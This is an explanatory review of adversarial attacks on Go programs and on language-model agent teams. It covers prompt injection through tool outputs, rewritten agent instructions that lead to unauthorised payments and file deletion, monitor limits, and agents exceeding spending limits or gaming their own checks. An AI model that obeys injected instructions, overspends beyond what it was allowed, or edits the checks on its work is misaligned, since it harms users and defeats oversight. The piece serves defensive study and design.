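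In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move. The adversary practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo by luring the program into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly rated as safe. People could learn to use the same trick.

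Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In the first, KataGo's developer started a small share of the program's practice games from positions that occur in the attack. The original adversary never beat the defended program, but after further training against it, the adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation on its old strategy. That training took 8% of the computing used for the defence.

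Another adversary exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The developer later added positions from newer attacks to the training, but another adversary beat the updated network with a larger ring of stones.

In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. In each round, it quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that adversary with 256 visits. After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 42% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 65,536 visits.

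Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had played no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing that went into the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made the program harder to beat when it searched more.

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. Trained from scratch, the new program reached the level of top human players. A retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a program of this kind, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

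### How far each program is from a guarantee

Go is too large for a program's exploitability to be calculated exactly, but a successful attack sets a lower limit on it. If players take each colour equally often, a perfect player wins at least half its games on average. A program that wins only 3% of its games against some adversary therefore has an exploitability of at least 0.47 wins per game.

| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability |
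|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% | At least 0.47 |
| Known positions (December 2023) | 512 | 91% | At least 0.41 |
| Known positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% | At least 0.15 |
| Known positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | At least 0.06 |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | At least 0.31 |
| Nine rounds, fresh adversary | 4,096 | 4% | No limit shown |
| Nine rounds, last adversary | 65,536 | 42% | No limit shown |
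| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | At least 0.28 |

The program may still have been unsafe in the two rows without a limit. When an adversary wins less than half its games, its results can't show by this measure that the program plays worse than a perfect player, but a stronger adversary's results might.

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness that they can test without solving the game:

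- Human robustness: nobody can make the program commit a losing blunder that a human wouldn't commit.
- Training-compute robustness: it takes a lot of computing to train an adversary that beats the program.
- Inference-compute robustness: the program can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during play.

None of the defended programs had human robustness. The nine-round defence did best on the last definition, at least against the fresh adversary. The definition based on training compute measures how much compute an attack takes, which is useful for a designer who knows roughly how much attackers have. But that amount can fall suddenly when somebody publishes a successful attack. Human experts reproduced several of the attacks on the defended programs by hand, using no training compute.

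### Why the defences failed

Programs with different networks shared the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play caused it. A program that plays only opponents that evaluate positions the way it does has little incentive to explore positions that they all misjudge. KataGo seems to have learned to judge whether a group is safe in a way that works for ordinary shapes but fails for rings.

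Training on examples didn't correct the general mistake. The later attacks used rings of different sizes with different stones inside them. A human who understands one of these attacks can handle the others just as easily, but each variation was partly new to the program. Defending against one fixed attack took little computing, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

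Tseng and colleagues suggest more efficient ways of finding attacks, so that a program can train on many more of them, and methods that generalise better from a few attacks. They also suggest training against a population of strategies, or updating the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. ResTNet (2024), a program that combines the two kinds of network, was more robust than a convolutional program of similar size on a set of ring positions, but Tseng and colleagues report that it was still vulnerable.

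### Trained strategies and solved games

The Go results are consistent with the minimax theorem. Go has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, but self-play didn't find it. In two-player limit hold'em, the worst-case calculation includes every possible reply, so its bound covers opponents that nobody has thought of, whereas a training run includes only the replies that its adversaries found.

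Results against human experts are weak evidence about a strategy's worst case. KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to an adversary that amateurs could beat. The Stratego program Ataraxos has played a match against a human expert, but an adversary that could practise against a frozen copy of it for millions of games would be a much harder test.

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier in Go than in most other settings, because the programs are so strong and an opponent has a limited set of legal moves. This is a good reason to doubt that stronger average performance will make other trained agents robust. However, their evidence comes mainly from one family of programs trained in a similar way. They didn't test methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, which might do better.

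A Go program also has to choose its own move in every position, even in positions it evaluates badly. But a robot can often stop, and a designer can give it a shield or safety filter that doesn't depend on what it has learned. Adversarial training can then improve how well the robot does its job, while the designer separately checks the rule that prevents collisions.

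## Do these guarantees carry over to language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a program that reads text, uses a language model to decide what to do, and acts through tools such as email or a payment system. Agents may work as a team or negotiate with agents that belong to someone else. A designer can still ask how badly such an agent could do, but most of the methods described so far need information that is unavailable for language-model agents.

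### What is missing

Solving a game requires a complete list of actions, but Ray (2026) points out in *What Can Be Enforced?* that the actions of language-model agents carry unbounded data. An email can contain any text, so no table or graph can list every email an agent might send. The messages an agent receives are just as varied, and a single sentence can mislead it. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that all six agent teams they studied could accept faulty code if a comment in it claimed that the bug had been fixed.

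The designer also needs a payoff that measures harm. A poker program can calculate its payoff by counting chips, but deciding whether an email was harmful requires judgment. Researchers often use another language model to make that judgment, and that model makes mistakes.

A worst-case outcome is also specific to one strategy. A language model with fixed settings has a mixed strategy, because each possible reply to a prompt with the same exact wording has a fixed probability. But those probabilities can change a great deal when the wording changes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could agree on a number. With no malicious agents present, groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded in 75.4% of runs, but in only 59.1% when their instructions mentioned that there might be malicious agents.

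### Designing a team against an attacker

Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, apply the max-min idea to whole teams of agents. They describe a team by its agents, its tools and a graph of who can talk to whom. An attacker may rewrite the instructions of up to ε agents but can't change the tools or the graph. The designer commits to a team first and the attacker replies knowing it, which game theorists call a Stackelberg game. The designer's problem is

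max over teams of ( quality without an attack + η × safety under the worst attack )

Quality and safety are expected scores from 1 to 5, and η is the weight on safety. In most of the experiments, η and ε are both 1.

This formula doesn't set a minimum level of safety, because high quality can make up for low safety. With η = 1, a team that scores 5 for quality and 2 for safety beats one that scores 3 for each. A designer who needs a minimum would have to choose the highest-quality team among those that meet it.

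Nobody can search all possible teams or attacks, so language models propose them. The program repeats these steps 25 times:

1. The designer, GPT-5.1, receives an earlier team, chosen at random but with a preference for high scorers. It makes a small change, such as adding an agent or rewriting one agent's instructions.
2. The new team performs its task without an attack, and a judge model scores the quality.
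3. The attacker, Qwen3:32b, tries 25 attacks one after another, learning from the strongest so far. Each attack runs once, and a second judge model scores the safety.
4. The program stores the team with its scores and the five strongest attacks, which the designer sees if it works on that team again.

At the end, the program keeps the team with the highest total score. Nöther and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with human ratings of 50 runs and found close agreement, at 0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

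The method was tested in six simulated environments, four from a benchmark called BAD-ACTS and two from another called AgentDojo. The starting teams already had common defences that restrict which tools the agents can use, but attackers still got them to send large sums of money to a bank account and to run code that deleted all of the user's files. The table gives safety scores for the BAD-ACTS environments. Each score is the average of the five lowest in 25 runs.

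| Environment | Starting team, no attack | Starting team, attacked | MaMa's team, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

In all six environments, MaMa's teams were also safer than teams with added guardian agents, which stop a run when they notice a malicious action, and teams found by running the same search for quality alone. The extra safety came with little or no loss of quality. In many of MaMa's teams, any important action needs one agent to request it, another to draft it and a third to approve it.

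### Stronger attackers and other models

Most of the teams stayed safe when the attacker controlled up to three agents, although the designer had prepared for only one. Beyond three, safety often dropped steeply. Nöther and colleagues also designed teams to withstand two or three compromised agents, and conclude that this makes teams safer but somewhat lowers their quality. Their results only partly support this, because designing for three instead of one lowered quality in all four environments (from 3.4 to 1.5 for the personal assistant) but raised safety in only two.

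The teams also kept most of their safety when other models played the agents or the attacker. Across 32 combinations of environment, agent model and attacker model, the safety score was never below 3.73.

In another test, the attacker had to make a particular agent perform a particular harmful action, and a fixed rule decided whether it had succeeded. In travel planning, the attacker succeeded 56% of the time against the starting team and 17% against MaMa's team. In code generation, the rates were 47% and 25%. Nöther and colleagues also hid malicious instructions in the output of tools. This worked 24% of the time against MaMa's personal assistant team, compared with 46% for the starting team. In code generation, simply telling agents to treat marked text as data did slightly better than MaMa.

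These are large improvements, but an attack that works one time in four is still a serious problem if it can delete a user's files.

### Why the measured worst case is not a bound

The safety score depends heavily on which model looks for attacks. Nöther and colleagues compared six attackers on travel planning:

| Attacker | Average safety under its five strongest attacks |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 4.84 |
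| GPT-5-mini | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-r1:70b | 3.04 |
| Llama-3.3:70b | 2.68 |
| Qwen3:32b | 2.4 |
| Gemma3:27b | 2.2 |

A search with only Mistral-7b would have found almost nothing wrong. A more capable model isn't always a better attacker, because it may refuse to help. Nöther and colleagues chose Qwen3:32b over other models partly for this reason. As with the Go programs, a better attacker may always turn up later.

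The search is also short. An attacker with a 1% chance of thinking of a certain attack on each try has only a 22% chance of finding it in 25 tries. Each attack also runs only once, so an attack that works in one run out of ten will usually look harmless.

Averaging also hides the worst result. Five attacks that score 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3 average 3.8, and so do five that score 5, 5, 5, 3 and 1. But some of the lowest scores are due to chance, which makes an attack look stronger than it is. The reported number can therefore be above or below the true worst case, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum, though it is useful for comparing designs that face the same search.

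### Teams with a faulty member

Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to study teams in which one agent makes mistakes. One method of introducing mistakes rewrites the agent's instructions so that it still does its job but adds errors that are hard to notice. The other intercepts the agent's messages and, by default, corrupts a fifth of the lines or sentences in each message. They tested six teams, covering three kinds of structure, on coding, maths, translation and judging texts.

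| Structure | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical: one agent oversees others who talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat: all agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear: each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The ranking was the same for both models and both kinds of fault. The sizes of the losses are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams. There were also only two teams of each kind, and in both hierarchical teams the faulty agent was a worker, not the overseer. In two of the other teams, a fault in the agent that gave instructions did more damage than one in the agent that followed them. A hierarchy may therefore do much worse when the overseer is faulty.

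Huang and colleagues repaired most of the damage from faulty agents by telling agents to challenge each other's work and adding an inspector to check and correct every message. In one linear team, a faulty coder reduced the score on programming problems from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two measures together brought it back to 75.0. However, an inspector that can rewrite every message would be an ideal target for an attacker.

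Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, got what looks like the opposite ranking from more than 29,000 runs with newer models. They left the agents unchanged but damaged, delayed or dropped messages between them. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. But the flat team had a second route that carried an undamaged copy of the evidence to the agent making the final decision, while the hierarchical team had one supervisor that depended on one worker. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical teams, the top agent could compare several answers to the same question. In both studies, the teams that did best had another source for the information that the fault had damaged, and labels such as "flat" and "hierarchical" do not reliably show whether a team has one.

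A second source doesn't help if the same fault affects both. Agents may also fail to notice that they need a second source. When a message arrived with parts missing but still looked normal, 76.2% of the resulting failures gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong.

### Agreement between language models

The classical results on Byzantine agents apply to programs that follow a fixed procedure, and language models may not follow one. In Berdoz and colleagues' experiment, only 41.6% of 600 runs without malicious agents ended in valid agreement. Most of the other runs ran out of time. Groups of 4 succeeded more often than groups of 16.

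In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a simple program to filter out the highest and lowest proposals before each agent saw them. This is the same method that protected the temperature sensors. With 15 honest agents and 2 malicious ones, a small Llama model reached agreement in 1 of 10 runs without the filter and in all 10 with it.

The filter kept working even when more than a third of the agents were malicious, but this was because those agents pushed towards extreme values and had no information about the filter. The classical proof doesn't cover this system because it requires each agent to calculate its next value with a fixed formula from the values left after filtering, and here the language model chose the next value. A designer could restore the guarantee by having ordinary code apply the formula as well, but this would leave the language model with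 nothing to decide.

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports much better results, with teams still agreeing on maths problems when six of their seven members were malicious. This doesn't refute the one-third threshold, because an honest agent can work out a maths answer for itself, unlike the order a general gave to someone else. The paper also proposes a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. Lee and colleagues object that this method relies on malicious agents to report their confidence honestly, and instead have the receiving agent judge each message.

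### Limits outside the model

A designer can use a gate to guarantee some things without knowing how the language model will behave. A gate is a program that checks each action before it takes effect, much like a shield. Ray proves which rules a gate can enforce without blocking any permitted action. For such a rule, a violation must happen at a definite moment, and the gate must be able to track whatever the rule depends on.

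| Rule | Can a gate guarantee it? |
|---|---|
| Never send one recipient more than a fixed total per day | Yes |
| Send nothing after the user withdraws permission | Yes |
| Never email personal data to an unapproved recipient | Only as reliably as a judge recognises personal data |
| Follow every payment with a confirmation eventually | No, because the gate can't undo a payment if the confirmation never comes |

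The guarantee also depends on how the designer builds the gate. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026) notes that its guarantee fails if an agent can reach a tool without going through the gate. *Bounded Loops* (2026) requires that an agent and the program that checks its work share no write permissions, since an agent that could edit the check could pass it without doing the work.

A gate must also check permissions when the agent acts. In an invented example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a company lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

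An agent can exceed some limits before a monitor stops it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that a monitor can stop an agent after a fixed number of steps, but can measure how much text a model has processed only after each call ends, so the last call may exceed the budget. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) shows that if a monitor stops an agent after B forbidden actions, and up to m actions can happen between checks, the agent can take at most B + m − 1 forbidden actions. With B = 3 and m = 4, the maximum is 6. This bound holds against any adversary, but only for actions that the monitor recognises as forbidden.

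### An agent that negotiates

Putting a spending limit in an agent's instructions doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), language models bought and sold products from each other. Buyers were told to reject any price above their budget, but some still agreed to pay more. Another language model read each conversation to identify the agreed price, so a gate that relied on it could make mistakes too. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a safer format for its negotiation tests. Each offer includes the price as a separate number alongside the free text, so a gate can check the number and ignore the text.

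Suppose an agent buys spare parts and can write whatever it likes to sellers, but a payment program rejects any deal above $100. In the worst case, the agent pays $100 and the seller sends nothing, so the agent can lose at most $100 on any deal, however persuasive or dishonest the seller is. But a dishonest seller can offer another deal, so the total loss depends on what else the payment program limits.

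| Limits enforced by the payment program | Largest possible loss in a day |
|---|---|
| $100 per deal | Unlimited |
| $100 per deal and $500 per seller per day | Unlimited, because the number of sellers is |
| $100 per deal and 20 deals per day | $2,000 |
| $100 per deal and $500 per day in total | $500 |

Even the last limit allows a loss of $182,500 over a year. The program also has to set the money aside when it approves a deal. If it waits until it pays, the agent could make a hundred deals at once that each seem to fit within the remaining $500.

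If the company runs ten of these agents, each with its own limit of $500 a day, it could lose $5,000 in a day. If the agents run on the same language model, a message that fools one of them may fool the rest. A single limit for the whole group would cap the total loss even if they all failed together.

These limits cover only money that passes through the payment program. They don't stop an agent from overpaying within the limit, revealing the highest price the company would pay, or promising to place more orders next month. The designer could prevent the last two by allowing both sides to exchange only prices from a fixed list. The agent could no longer negotiate in words, but the negotiation would become a game with a finite list of actions, and a program could calculate its worst case.
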